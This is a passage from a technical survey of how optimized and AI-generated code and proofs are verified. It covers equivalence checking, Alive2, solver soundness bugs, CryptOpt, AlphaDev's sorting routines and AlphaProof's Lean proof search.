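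Proofs of correctness also often leave out timing. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that wrote internal specifications and proofs for the library curve25519-dalek. The proofs cover the library's outputs but not constant-time execution or resistance to side channels. CryptoProver changed no executable code, so it could not have introduced a timing leak, but a superoptimizer could because it rewrites the code.

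A checker can cover some timing leaks if its specification includes them. In *Automatic Equivalence Checking of UF+IA Programs*, Lopes and Monteiro describe the general idea of comparing a program with itself. Two copies receive the same public inputs but different secrets, and the checker looks for any observable difference. If the observations include every branch the program takes, the leaky power calculation fails the check, because 1111 and 1000 lead to different branches. The version that always multiplies passes if it also selects the result without a branch. Somebody still has to list what an attacker can observe, and the proof doesn't cover anything left out, such as power consumption or an instruction that takes longer for large numbers.

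### Loops

If the number of passes through a loop depends on the input, a checker can't translate the programs into a fixed-length list of equations. It instead finds a relation between the two programs that holds at the start of every pass.

In one of Bansal's examples, a C program halves each of 1,024 numbers by dividing by 2, and the compiled version does it by shifting bits to the right. The C program counts passes with i and the machine code counts them with r. The relation is that i = r and that both programs' memories have the same contents. The checker then has three things to prove:

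1. The relation holds before the loops start.
2. If it holds before a pass, it still holds after both programs complete that pass, and they either both continue or both stop.
3. If it holds when the loops end, the outputs are the same.

None of these steps contains a loop, so a solver can check each one, and together they cover any number of passes. (The numbers must be unsigned. Dividing −1 by 2 in C gives 0, but shifting its bits right normally gives −1.)

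The difficult part is finding the relation, which data-driven equivalence checking does with a small search checked by a solver. It runs both programs on test inputs and looks for a pattern in the recorded values. If i is 0, 1 and 2 when r is 0, 2 and 4, the checker guesses that r = 2i. The solver must then prove the guess, so a wrong one does no harm. A failed proof yields a counterexample that improves the next guess.

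Compilers can also change the structure of a loop, which makes it harder to match points in one program with points in the other. In Bansal's example, the compiler splits a loop with 1,000 passes in two, and the later loop handles four numbers at a time. He estimates that trying every possible match would take millions of years. His team's method makes the search manageable by using counterexamples to discard some matches and rank the others. No method can always find the right match and relation, so the checker remains incomplete.

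People can also help write the proof. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) reports equivalence proofs for 15 pairs of cryptographic arithmetic routines, totaling about 19,000 lines. For one of these, Montgomery reduction, the team matched the blocks of code inside the loop and extended the result to the whole loop. They already had a proof that the original was correct, so proving equivalence showed the optimized version was correct too.

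Lopes and Monteiro's tool, CORK, instead replaces a loop with a formula for its result after n passes. This works only for simple loops, and CORK calculates with ordinary whole numbers, which never wrap round as a processor's do. Under CORK's definition, two programs are partially equivalent if they give the same observable results whenever both finish, so a program that never finishes is partially equivalent to every other program.

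### What Alive2 found in LLVM

Alive2 handles loops by unrolling them a fixed number of times and ignoring any input that needs more iterations. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (*Alive2*, 2021) used it to look for bugs in the LLVM compiler by comparing code before and after each optimization. This method, called translation validation, checks what the compiler did to a particular program but doesn't prove anything about the compiler's own 2.6 million lines of code.

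The Alive2 team ran the tool on the roughly 36,000 functions in LLVM's test suite that exercise this kind of optimization, and it flagged 121 violations of refinement. Fifteen came from bugs in Alive2 itself or from tests that were supposed to fail, and some of the others were already known. The team reported 47 new bugs, and developers had fixed 28 by the time the paper came out.

In one bug, the original code added four 8-bit numbers in order. LLVM changed this to add the first to the third and the second to the fourth, then combine the results. With 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original running total stays between −128 and 127, but the new version starts by calculating 100 + 100, which overflows. LLVM had kept a marker on the additions that made overflow undefined, so the new code could go wrong on inputs that the original handled correctly. The fix was to remove the marker.

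Other bugs arose because developers disagreed about what LLVM's intermediate language meant. Its manual was vague about how an instruction that chooses between two values should behave when one of them is undefined. Lopes and colleagues identified at least five possible rules and found that different parts of the compiler followed different ones, so it produced wrong code. A solver could not determine which rule was right, so the researchers had to get the developers to agree on one.

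Alive2 also misses bugs. When Lopes and colleagues tried it on 36 known bugs chosen at random, it found 29. One of the seven it missed appeared only after about 65,000 passes through a loop, and another involved an infinite loop. It missed the other five because of a simplifying assumption about how function calls affect memory. Writing out more passes of a loop helps catch some bugs, but it also makes the formulas larger, so the solver runs out of time or memory more often.

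Alive2 could not handle most of the code when it was tested on ordinary software. Its team compiled five programs, including the database SQLite, and checked about 24,400 pairs, each consisting of a function before and after optimization changed it. Alive2 proved about 22% of the pairs correct up to its loop limit and found 84 violations. More than half of the pairs used features it did not support, and it ran out of time on most of the rest.

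Alive2's developers accepted some missed bugs to avoid false alarms, which would have wasted compiler engineers' time. This makes sense for finding compiler bugs, because a missed bug leaves the engineers no worse off than before. But a search that relies on Alive2 to reject wrong programs might find one that Alive2 misses and accept it as correct.

### What the proof relies on

An "unsatisfiable" result for a loop-free program proves equivalence on a real processor only if the solver's formula describes that processor correctly. For example, when an x86 processor adds two 32-bit numbers, it clears the upper half of the 64-bit register that receives the result. If the checker's model left the upper half unchanged, the checker could accept two programs as equivalent even though they give different results on a real machine.

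In *Stratified Synthesis* (2016), Heule, Schkufza and colleagues found errors of this general kind in existing models. They started with instructions whose behavior they knew and used them to derive formulas for others. According to Shape of Code's *Learning a cpu's instruction set* (2018), 51 starting instructions led to about 1,795 formulas, out of a possible 3,683. They compared the learned formulas with hand-written ones where these were available. The two differed on 58 instructions, and in those cases the hand-written versions contained an error.

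Sometimes an instruction has no single correct model. The x86 specification leaves the value of the overflow flag undefined after certain bit rotations, and some AMD and Intel processors set it differently. A program that reads the flag can behave differently on these processors, so a proof based on one processor's behavior may not hold for another.

The solver can also be wrong. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes an error in cvc5, a widely used SMT solver. TBTL found it while testing a tool for zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a calculation is correct without revealing the data. These programs use arithmetic modulo a very large prime. The solver returned "unsatisfiable" for the equation 2a + b = 4, although setting a = 2 and b = 0 solves it.

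The mistake came from a shortcut for binary numbers. If a and b are single bits, 2a + b is at most 3, so it cannot equal 4. But the solver applied the shortcut before checking whether a and b were bits, and nothing in the formula required them to be. TBTL fixed the bug by moving six lines of code, and cvc5's developers merged the change on February 27, 2026.

A false "unsatisfiable" from the solver is dangerous because it makes a wrong program look proven. A false "satisfiable" is easier to catch, since the solver normally supplies an input on which the programs supposedly differ, and anyone can run both programs on that input. An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no input to test, but some solvers can produce a proof that a separate program can check, which reduces the need to trust the solver.

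Solvers other than cvc5 have also had bugs. While developing Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six soundness bugs in Z3, the solver it uses. Bansal's team found a wrong answer in Yices. Alive2's trusted base includes all of Z3, the LLVM code that reads programs in, and about 23,000 lines of its own code. Even rare errors matter in a long search, though none of this means that a typical proof is likely to be wrong.

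### CryptOpt: random search with a proved checker

Kuepper and colleagues reduced this trusted base by proving their equivalence checker correct. Their system, CryptOpt, optimizes the arithmetic used in cryptography. It works with Fiat Cryptography, a compiler that turns mathematical descriptions of this arithmetic into programs with no branches or loops. Fiat Cryptography has a correctness proof in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and all major web browsers use code it generated.

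CryptOpt starts with a random but correct translation of one of these programs into x86 instructions. It then changes the order of two calculations, or replaces an instruction with another that does the same job. It times both versions on the actual processor and keeps the change unless the new version is slower. A typical run starts from 20 versions, tries 1,000 changes on each, and then tries another 180,000 on the most promising one.

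STOKE can go through incorrect programs before it finds a faster correct one, but CryptOpt tries only changes that should preserve the program's meaning. This lets it handle routines of more than 1,000 instructions. It also makes the checker mainly a safeguard against bugs in CryptOpt itself, and Kuepper and colleagues expect every normal result to pass. CryptOpt's record is therefore weaker evidence of how well a checker works when a search produces many wrong candidates.

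The checker runs both programs with symbols in place of numbers and simplifies the results using rules proved in Coq. For example, it rewrites both x + (y + z) and (z + x) + y as the sum of x, y and z in a fixed order, so the two match. It accepts the programs if all their outputs match. These rules are much simpler than a full SMT solver, so the checker may reject correct programs that need more complicated reasoning. Checking multiplication for Curve25519, an encryption standard used on the web, took less than a third of a second, and the slowest routine to check took about five minutes.

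The Coq proof shows that whenever the checker accepts two programs, they are equivalent from every starting state that meets certain conditions, such as valid memory addresses. To count as equivalent, the output arrays must hold the right values, certain registers must keep their original values, and all memory outside the program's working area must be unchanged. Because of the proof, users don't have to trust the search, the checker's code or any outside solver, but they still have to trust Coq and the model of the x86 instructions. That model covers only about 40 kinds of instruction, so it has less room for error than a model of the whole processor.

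The theorem does not cover running time. Kuepper and colleagues argue in prose that the original programs contain no branches or memory addresses that depend on secrets, and that none of CryptOpt's changes introduces any. The checker supports this argument by rejecting all jumps and allowing only memory addresses at fixed distances from known starting points. These restrictions rule out the leak in the power calculation, but they do not prove that every instruction takes the same time regardless of the data.

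On ten processors, CryptOpt's code ran on average 1.74 times as fast as GCC's and 1.40 times as fast as Clang's. Multiplication for secp256k1, the elliptic curve Bitcoin uses, was 2.62 times as fast as GCC's version, according to the CryptOpt project page, but multiplication for the curve P-521 was 3% slower.

Kuepper and colleagues also report an average speed-up of 1.04 over the hand-written assembly in Bitcoin's cryptographic library. They could not check this code for equivalence because Fiat Cryptography had no matching program to compare it with. The hand-written assembly was also a fairly easy target. A participant in a discussion of using CryptOpt in the library, *PROOF-OF-CONCEPT Replace x86_64 asm by CryptOpt output #1254* (2023), observed that GCC already beat the hand-written assembly significantly.

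BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library, uses CryptOpt's code for Curve25519. According to the project page, the code needed slight manual changes to follow BoringSSL's rules for one register. Such changes could introduce errors, but the checker also works on hand-edited code, so it can check the edited version. BoringSSL's *Add saturated X25519 for x86_64+ADX running Linux*, which appears to be the relevant update, reports 31.2% more Curve25519 operations per second. Some of that gain may come from a new way of storing the numbers and from newer processor instructions, not from the search. BoringSSL's Curve25519 functions for multiplication and squaring call the assembly routines directly.

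## AlphaDev: sorting routines tested on every ordering

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev searches for short machine-code routines. It checks each candidate by running it on a fixed list of inputs and comparing the results with the right answers, instead of using an SMT solver or a proof assistant. This kind of test could miss errors in most programs, but for small sorting routines it can cover every possible input, so passing it is as good as a proof.

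Most of these routines sort three, four or five numbers. They matter because a library runs them many times when it sorts one long list. *A new implementation for std::sort* (Vaish and Mankowitz, 2023) contains the code for such a sort, which splits the list around a chosen value, splits the parts again, and uses a separate routine once a part is short enough.

### Writing a program as a game

In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) set up the search as a single-player game. Each move appends an x86 instruction to the program. The instruction can copy a value, compare two registers, or copy a value only if the last comparison had a certain result (a conditional move). Routines for lists of varying length can also use jumps.

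The state of the game consists of the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after running it on each test input. After each move, the player receives rewards for correctness and speed. The correctness reward is based on comparing the program's outputs with the expected ones, and the speed reward on either the number of instructions or the measured running time. The game ends after a limited number of moves, and the player wins if the program is correct and fast.

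AlphaDev chooses its moves using an extension of AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go. A neural network takes the current state and predicts which instructions are promising and how much reward the rest of the game will bring. Before each move, a tree search tries out continuations. It mostly follows the network's suggestions at first, then shifts toward the continuations with the highest predicted reward. AlphaDev then picks a move based on how often the search visited each option. Training adjusts the network to suggest the moves that the search visited most, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

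The network predicts correctness and speed separately, so AlphaDev had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. Training took at most two days on specialized chips. For comparison, the team built a random search modeled on STOKE, which went through up to 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev needed at most 12 million. The random search did worse than AlphaDev when it started from nothing, but matched it on the fixed-length sorts when it started from a good existing program.

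### When a finite test amounts to a proof

Three 32-bit numbers have 2^96 possible combinations, but AlphaDev tests a three-element routine on only 13. This is enough because the routine can only copy the numbers and compare them with each other.

In the inputs 5, 9, 2 and 40, 700, 31, the middle value comes first, then the largest, then the smallest. If at some point each register holds the number from the same input position in both runs, this is still true after the next instruction. A copy moves the number from the same position in both runs. A comparison gives the same result in both because the inputs have the same order, so a conditional move copies in both runs or in neither. Each output therefore comes from the same input position in both runs, and a routine that turns 5, 9, 2 into 2, 5, 9 must also turn 40, 700, 31 into 31, 40, 700.

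One test for each ordering pattern is therefore enough. Three numbers have 13 patterns:

- No ties: 123, 132, 213, 231, 312, 321
- The two smallest are equal: 112, 121, 211
- The two largest are equal: 122, 212, 221
- All equal: 111

Each pattern for n numbers consists of a division of the positions into k groups of equal numbers and an order for those groups. If S(n, k) is the number of ways to form the groups, there are S(n, k) × k! patterns with k groups, and the total is the sum of these over every k from 1 to n. For three numbers, this gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 13.

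For these routines, the test is sound and complete. It compares the output with the correct sorted list, so it also catches a routine that returns numbers in order but has lost one of them. The argument still holds for routines with jumps if the jumps depend only on comparisons between the numbers or on the length of the list. A routine that handles several lengths needs testing on the patterns for each length.

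The argument depends on the restrictions. A routine with a constant in it could leave the list unsorted whenever the first number was 1,000,000 and still pass all 13 tests. A routine that read a register before writing to it could behave unpredictably, so the rules of the game forbid this. The comparisons must also put the numbers in a consistent order. The floating-point value NaN ("not a number") is not less than, equal to or greater than anything, so it fits none of the patterns. C++ does not require its sort function to handle it.

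### The swap move

AlphaDev's three-element routine saves one instruction with a step that its developers call the swap move. The C++ version, which Gelmi (2022), in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, contributed to the LLVM compiler project, sorts A, B and C as follows:

1. Swap B and C if necessary, so that B ≤ C.
2. Let m be the smaller of A and C, and put the larger one in third place.
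3. If m < B, leave the first two places as they are. Otherwise, put B first and m second.

When m < B, a standard routine would copy m into first place, but AlphaDev's leaves A there. This works because m is either A or C, and C is not smaller than B, so if m is smaller than B, it must be A, which is already in first place. In the notation of Mankowitz and colleagues, the standard routine calculates min(A, B, C) for first place and AlphaDev's calculates min(A, B), which is the same whenever B ≤ C.

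Without step 1, the shortcut can give the wrong result. Given 2, 3, 1, the smaller of A and C, m, is 1, so 2 goes into third place. Since m is less than 3, the first two places stay as they are, and the result is 2, 3, 2. With step 1, the list first becomes 2, 1, 3. Then m is 2, which is not less than 1, so 1 goes first and 2 second, giving 1, 2, 3. A comment in Gelmi's code notes the assumption that B and C are already in order. The five-element routine uses the shortcut three times, each time after earlier steps have made this assumption true.

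The shortcut also shows why the test must include ties. If step 3 used m ≤ B instead of m < B, the routine would still sort all six patterns without ties, because m and B would never be equal. But given 2, 1, 1, it would return 2, 1, 2.

### Why the test becomes too slow for longer lists

| Numbers to sort | Ordering patterns | Lists of 0s and 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 8 |
| 4 | 75 | 16 |
| 5 | 541 | 32 |
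| 6 | 4,683 | 64 |
| 7 | 47,293 | 128 |
| 8 | 545,835 | 256 |

AlphaDev repeats the test after every move, so the number of patterns limits how many programs it can try. Ten numbers, for example, have about 102 million patterns. Mankowitz and colleagues found that training already slowed considerably with six numbers, and they considered larger sizes intractable with this test.

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps that each compare two values and swap them if they are out of order. By the well-known zero-one principle, a network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s sorts every list. Testing only those lists would reduce the tests for seven numbers from 47,293 to 128.

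The zero-one principle does not hold for AlphaDev's programs, because they can compare two values and then move a third. The paper's supplement includes a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four 0s and 1s but turns 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3, 4. Replacing the 1 in that list with 0 and the larger numbers with 1 gives 1, 1, 1, 0. The program sorts this new list correctly only because some comparisons are now ties and trigger different moves.

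The team fixed this with an extra rule for conditional moves. If the last comparison was a tie on some list of 0s and 1s, the move's source and destination must both already hold the tied value. The team proved that the zero-one principle holds for every program that follows this rule. The new test never accepts an incorrect program, but it may reject some correct ones. With this test and several changes to the learning system, AlphaDev shortened the routine for six numbers by three instructions, the routine for seven by two and the routine for eight by one.

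### Shorter programs and faster programs

In the next table, Sort 3 sorts exactly three numbers and VarSort 3 sorts up to three. The human benchmarks are sorting networks, and the variable-length routines select between networks.

| Routine | Human benchmark, instructions | AlphaDev, in the paper | AlphaDev, in the released code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
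| Sort 5 | 46 | 42 | 43 |
| VarSort 3 | 33 | 21 | 25 |
| VarSort 4 | 66 | 37 | 57 |
| VarSort 5 | 115 | 63 | 80 |

The team chose a 43-instruction routine for sorting five numbers because it led to faster C++ code. The variable-length routines probably differ for a similar reason, since the shortest ones were not the fastest.

The relationship between length and speed depends on whether the program has jumps. Among routines without jumps, the correlation between the number of instructions and the running time was between 0.98 and 1.00. Among those with jumps, it was 0.65 for VarSort 3, −0.02 for VarSort 4 and −0.68 for VarSort 5, where longer programs tended to be faster. One reason is that a program with jumps skips some of its instructions on each run, so its length doesn't measure how much work it does. A search for the shortest correct VarSort 5 program would therefore have favored slower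 ones.

The team therefore switched to measured running time for the variable-length routines. They ran each program many times on random inputs and took the fifth percentile, assuming that most interference slows a program down. The resulting routines took 3.9%, 5.3% and 5.8% less time than the human benchmarks for up to three, four and five numbers, respectively. VarSort 4 has a different structure from its benchmark. Given three or four numbers, it sorts the first three immediately, then puts the fourth in place if there is one.

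AlphaDev's solution to a programming competition problem had 29 instructions, compared with 13 for the human solution, but took about 12% less time because it used additions and subtractions instead of multiplications.

### A number decoder and a hash function

AlphaDev also produced a decoder that the ordering argument does not cover. It reads VarInt, a format that stores small numbers in fewer bytes. Seven bits of each byte hold part of the number, and the eighth shows whether another byte follows. The decoder was about three times as fast as the existing one on single values, but the team tested it on only 80 inputs, chosen to cover common uses. Five bytes have about 1.1 trillion possible values, and the decoder does arithmetic on them, so a few patterns cannot represent them all. An SMT solver could probably compare such a short program with the original on every input, but Mankowitz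 and colleagues report only the 80 tests.

AlphaDev also found a hash function, which turns data such as a name into a number that a program uses to locate related information. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) report in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* that the function was 30% faster on inputs of 9 to 16 bytes and that the open-source library Abseil now includes it.

Speed is easy to measure, but a good hash function must also avoid collisions, in which different inputs produce the same number. Some collisions are unavoidable. There are 2^128 possible 16-byte inputs, so if the output has 64 bits, an average of 2^64 inputs share each output. In practice, collisions should be rare among the data people actually use, but no finite list of tests can establish this for data nobody has seen yet. For example, a function that ignored the last byte would need less computation and might produce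 few collisions on a sample of names, but it would give the same number for every label from "measurement1" to "measurement9".

The *Nature* paper mentions hashing only as a possible extension, with the number of collisions as the measure of correctness. Mankowitz and Michi report the speedup but no collision results. The evidence for the hash function is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the sorting routines, although its use in a major library suggests that it works well in practice.

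### How the routines entered LLVM's library

The team rewrote AlphaDev's machine code in C++ before submitting it to LLVM. A compiler translates the C++ into machine code that may differ from AlphaDev's, so the original tests don't cover the code that people run. Testing the C++ versions on every pattern would work just as well, because they also only compare and copy numbers.

Gelmi submitted the change on January 24, 2022, and noted that the team had generated the functions using reinforcement learning. Two days later, Klauser (2022) and O'Dwyer (2022) both commented on the benchmarks and said they had not yet examined the code closely. Much of the later discussion was about C++ conventions.

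In February, O'Dwyer noticed that the new code made copies of the comparison function, the rule that decides which of two items comes first. LLVM's library avoids such copies, and he had expected an existing test to catch them. But that test sorted pointers and the new code ran only on numbers, so the test never ran the new code. Gelmi's final version extended the test to other types. The copies did not affect the sorted output, so no test of orderings could have revealed them.

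O'Dwyer later suggested postponing the change, partly because it altered that test so much. Klauser committed it on April 8, 2022, more than a year before the *Nature* paper appeared.

The new code applies only to numbers and simple comparisons, where the order of ties mostly doesn't matter because swapping two equal integers changes nothing. When the question came up again with a later change, Klauser (2024), in *Refactor `__cond_swap` and `__partially_sorted_swap`*, doubted that the order mattered for values with identical bits. It can matter for other data, such as people of the same age in a list sorted by age. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022) discusses the bugs that come to light when a library changes its sorting algorithm, and cites Hyrum's Law, that with enough users, somebody will depend on every behavior of a system. The C++ standard does not guarantee an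 order for ties in `std::sort`, but a program may still depend on the order it has always received.

In the paper's headline figures, AlphaDev's routines take up to 70% less time to sort five numbers and about 1.7% less to sort more than 250,000. The second figure varied across three processors and three types of number, from 2.8% less time to 1.2% more for a list of 262,144 numbers.

Most of the gain on short lists probably came from removing jumps. A processor predicts which way a jump will go and loses time when the prediction is wrong, which happens often with random data. Conditional moves need no prediction. Dionne (2022), who reviewed the change, thought this was essentially the source of the improvement, while Mankowitz and colleagues credited both the conditional moves and the swap move. The four-number routine supports Dionne's view, since it is an ordinary sorting network without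 the swap move, yet its running time fell by 57% to 75%, a larger drop than for the three-number routine on every processor and type of number.

### Later searches matched or beat AlphaDev

*Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) found comparable routines on an ordinary computer without a neural network. The search tracks what each unfinished program does to every ordering of the input. Three numbers can start in six orders. Putting two of them in order leaves three possible orders, and a finished routine leaves only one. The search prioritizes programs with fewer orders left, drops any program that has lost a number, and keeps only one of any programs that behave identically.

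Ullrich and Hack's fastest searches took 97 milliseconds for routines that sort three numbers, 2.4 seconds for four and 11 minutes for five. They report that AlphaDev took 6 minutes, 30 minutes and about 17.5 hours, on far more hardware. Much of the difference comes from the knowledge about sorting that they built into their search, whereas AlphaDev had to learn which unfinished programs were promising.

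Ullrich and Hack also found all 5,602 of the shortest three-number routines that passed their test. Each has 11 instructions, not counting those that load and store the numbers. In their benchmark, the fastest took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest 10.9, so jump-free routines of the same length can differ greatly in speed. AlphaDev's took 6.7 milliseconds, slightly longer than a C++ version they wrote by hand. When they used the routines inside a larger sort, their best one was only about 4% faster than AlphaDev's.

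Their test has a flaw, however. They used only the orderings without ties, reasoning that the order of equal numbers does not matter. But comparing equal numbers gives a third result, neither less nor greater, which these tests never produce. The faulty version of the swap move, which puts B first only if m > B and does nothing on a tie, takes 11 instructions in their instruction set. It passes all six tests, so it should be among the 5,602, but it turns 2, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 2. The conditional-move routine printed in the paper for three numbers handles ties correctly, but any other routine chosen from the 5,602 should also be tested on the seven patterns with ties.

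The flaw does not affect their proof that sorting four numbers takes at least 20 instructions, again not counting those that load and store them. Leaving out tests can let a wrong routine pass, but it cannot make a correct one fail. A two-week search of every 19-instruction program found none that passed even the weaker test, so no correct one exists with the instructions and single spare register they allowed. Adding eight instructions to load and store the four numbers gives 28, the length of both AlphaDev's routine and the human benchmark.

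These minimum lengths depend on which instructions the search may use. Mankowitz and colleagues had enumerated about 10^32 programs to show that no three-number routine was shorter than theirs. According to Ullrich and Hack, Cassio Neri then found shorter ones, one with a loop and another with different instructions. Ullrich and Hack's own search produced still faster routines when they allowed instructions that calculate the smaller or larger of two numbers. For five numbers, the time fell from 14.84 to 10.66 milliseconds, a bigger improvement than their search had made over AlphaDev with the original instructions.

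## AlphaProof: learning to prove theorems in Lean

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs, which Lean then checks. Like AlphaDev, it uses a search method adapted from AlphaZero. Thirteen tests can settle whether one of AlphaDev's routines sorts three numbers, but showing that a statement is true of every whole number takes a proof, because no number of tests can cover every case.

### A short proof in Lean

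This theorem states that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the formal statement. P and Q can be any two claims, and ∧ means "and". The hypothesis, named h, is that P and Q are both true, and the goal is to prove Q ∧ P. The remaining lines are tactics, commands that finish a goal or turn it into simpler ones:

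- `constructor` splits the goal into two goals, Q and P.
- `exact h.right` finishes the goal Q, because Q is the right half of h.
- `exact h.left` finishes the goal P in the same way.

The proof is complete when no goals remain. If the second tactic used `h.left` instead, Lean would report an error, because `h.left` proves P and the goal is Q. People writing a long proof can put `sorry` in place of any missing part. It closes any goal, so a finished proof may not contain it.

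Some tactics do much more. For example, `linarith` tries to derive one inequality from others. Nobody has to trust these tactics, because they only help build a proof term, a record of the whole argument, which Lean's proof kernel then checks. In the proof of Q ∧ P from the hypothesis h that P ∧ Q, the term is the pair ⟨h.right, h.left⟩, and the kernel confirms that the first part proves Q and the second proves P. A faulty tactic can produce a bad term, but the kernel will reject it unless the kernel itself has a bug.

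### Proof search as a game

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's search as a single-player game. The position is the list of hypotheses and remaining goals, and a move is a tactic. Each move deducts one point, which favors short proofs. The game ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or the computing budget runs out.

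If a tactic splits a goal, only the longest branch counts toward the score. Suppose one split leaves branches of 10 and 2 tactics, and another leaves two branches of 6. Both need 12 more tactics, but the first lowers the score by 10 points and the second by 6. This encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

A neural network with three billion parameters reads the position, suggests six tactics at a time and estimates how many steps are left. A tree search then tries the tactics in Lean and discards any that fail. To decide which tactic a to explore next from a position s, it picks the one with the highest value of

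Q(s, a) + c(s) × π(a | s)^(1/τ) × √(total visits to s's tactics) / (visits to a + 1)

Q is higher when the proof seems closer to completion. With the published settings, it is 1 if one step is left, 0.91 for ten steps and 0.37 for a hundred. The rest of the formula favors tactics that the search has rarely tried. c(s) controls the amount of exploration, and π is the probability the network assigns to the tactic. The constant τ is 200, which almost removes the effect of differences in π, so a tactic 500 times as likely as another gets only about 3% more weight. The network therefore influences the search mainly through the tactics it suggests and its estimates of how many steps are left.

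When a goal has split, every part needs a proof, so the search turns to the part that looks hardest. Proving the easier parts would be wasted effort if that one were impossible. The search gets extra suggestions for positions it visits often, the first batch after about 2,150 visits. Unlike AlphaDev, AlphaProof never commits to a move. It keeps a single tree for the whole attempt and can go back to any earlier position.

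Some of the proofs are very short. Problem 2 of the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives four positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) × a^a × b^b × c^c × d^d < 1

Hubert and colleagues print a proof with just two tactics. The first uses a library theorem about averages to show that a^a × b^b × c^c × d^d is at most a² + b² + c² + d², which removes the variable exponents. The second, `nlinarith`, proves the remaining inequality using hints from AlphaProof.

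During the search, AlphaProof's Lean environment uses temporary axioms that must not appear in a finished proof. One of them lets the search switch from proving a claim to disproving it. As a general rule, this axiom would make a claim true whenever assuming it leads to a contradiction, so any statement, true or false, could be proved. AlphaProof therefore checks each result as a complete file in standard Lean, and a further command confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three usual axioms.

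### Eighty million practice problems

The network first trained on code and mathematics totaling about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and then on 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. It then learned from its own attempts. A chess program can practice from the same starting position every time, but a prover needs many different theorems, and people had stated few of them formally.

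Hubert and colleagues obtained more through autoformalization. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and the team used these to train a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model then turned about one million problems into about 80 million formal statements by translating each one in many ways. This took about 100,000 TPU days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof spent learning to prove the statements.

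To improve the translator, the team had it translate problems that already had a correct formal statement. A version of AlphaProof with little computing time then tried to prove each translation equivalent to the correct statement, and the team trained the translator on the successes. This check can accept a wrong translation, because any two true statements are logically equivalent, including "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes". If AlphaProof could prove both the correct statement and a wrong translation, it could prove them equivalent. The limited computing time makes this unlikely for hard problems but not for easy ones.

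Lean experts judged the translator's first answer correct for only 60% of 50 IMO problems and 64% of 50 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Among the IMO problems, it correctly translated 81% of those in algebra but 33% of those in combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging things.

### Why wrong translations do little harm in training

Suppose the original problem is to show that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive number x. A translator could get this wrong in several ways:

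- If it leaves out the word "positive", the statement is false, because x = −1 gives −2. AlphaProof can disprove it.
- If it requires x to be both positive and negative, no such x exists, so the statement is true but empty. AlphaProof can prove it almost immediately.
- If it writes 1 instead of 2, the statement is true but weaker.

AlphaProof receives a reward only for correctly proving or disproving the statement it is given, so the reward is right even if that statement doesn't match the original problem. Rewards based on tests can be wrong, because an incorrect program can pass the tests.

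The same mistakes would matter a great deal in a problem that somebody wanted solved. The first would lead to the refutation of a claim nobody made, the second to a valid proof of a statement that applies to no case, and the third to a weaker theorem than the one wanted. Lean would accept all three results. Training may make AlphaProof better at finding such flaws, since contradictory hypotheses and forgotten conditions were probably common in its practice problems. This helps if someone reads the result and notices the faulty statement, but it also makes that check more important.

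AlphaProof tried to disprove the statement in half of its training attempts, so that it could disprove false translations rather than keep trying to prove them. A scheduling program gave a thousand times as much weight to problems that AlphaProof solved only some of the time as to problems it had mastered, and dropped any it had disproved. The network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs.

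### Extra training on a single problem

If an ordinary search fails, AlphaProof can resume training on variations of the problem. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini generates simpler versions, more general versions, possible intermediate steps and analogous problems. Another program makes systematic changes to the hypotheses and goals. The most promising variants are used to generate more, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands.

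AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original problem together. For a claim about every whole number n, it might first learn to prove the claim for even n, then use similar steps in the full proof. The variants only have to be valid Lean statements, so it doesn't matter if many of them are useless. Lean won't accept a proof of an easier variant as a proof of the original, because it checks the original separately.

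### How much each part contributed

Hubert and colleagues measured how more computing time affected AlphaProof's results on three sets of problems. miniF2F contains problems from high-school competitions, and the team corrected some faulty statements in it. formal-imo contains 258 non-geometry problems from past IMOs, and PutnamBench-test contains 189 problems from the Putnam.

| Method and average computing time per problem | miniF2F-test | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
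|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The extra training helped a lot on the harder sets, but 500 TPU days is a thousand times as much computing as 12 TPU hours. The table doesn't show how a search would have done with that much time, so some of the gain may come from more computing. The main training clearly mattered, since by the end of it AlphaProof could solve about 30% of the past IMO problems with only 300 search steps. Earlier versions couldn't solve that many even with far more steps.

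Even with the most computing time, AlphaProof solved only 20% of the combinatorics problems in formal-imo, compared with 76% of the number theory problems and 73% of the algebra problems. The translator was also worst at combinatorics, so AlphaProof may have had fewer realistic combinatorics problems to practice on.

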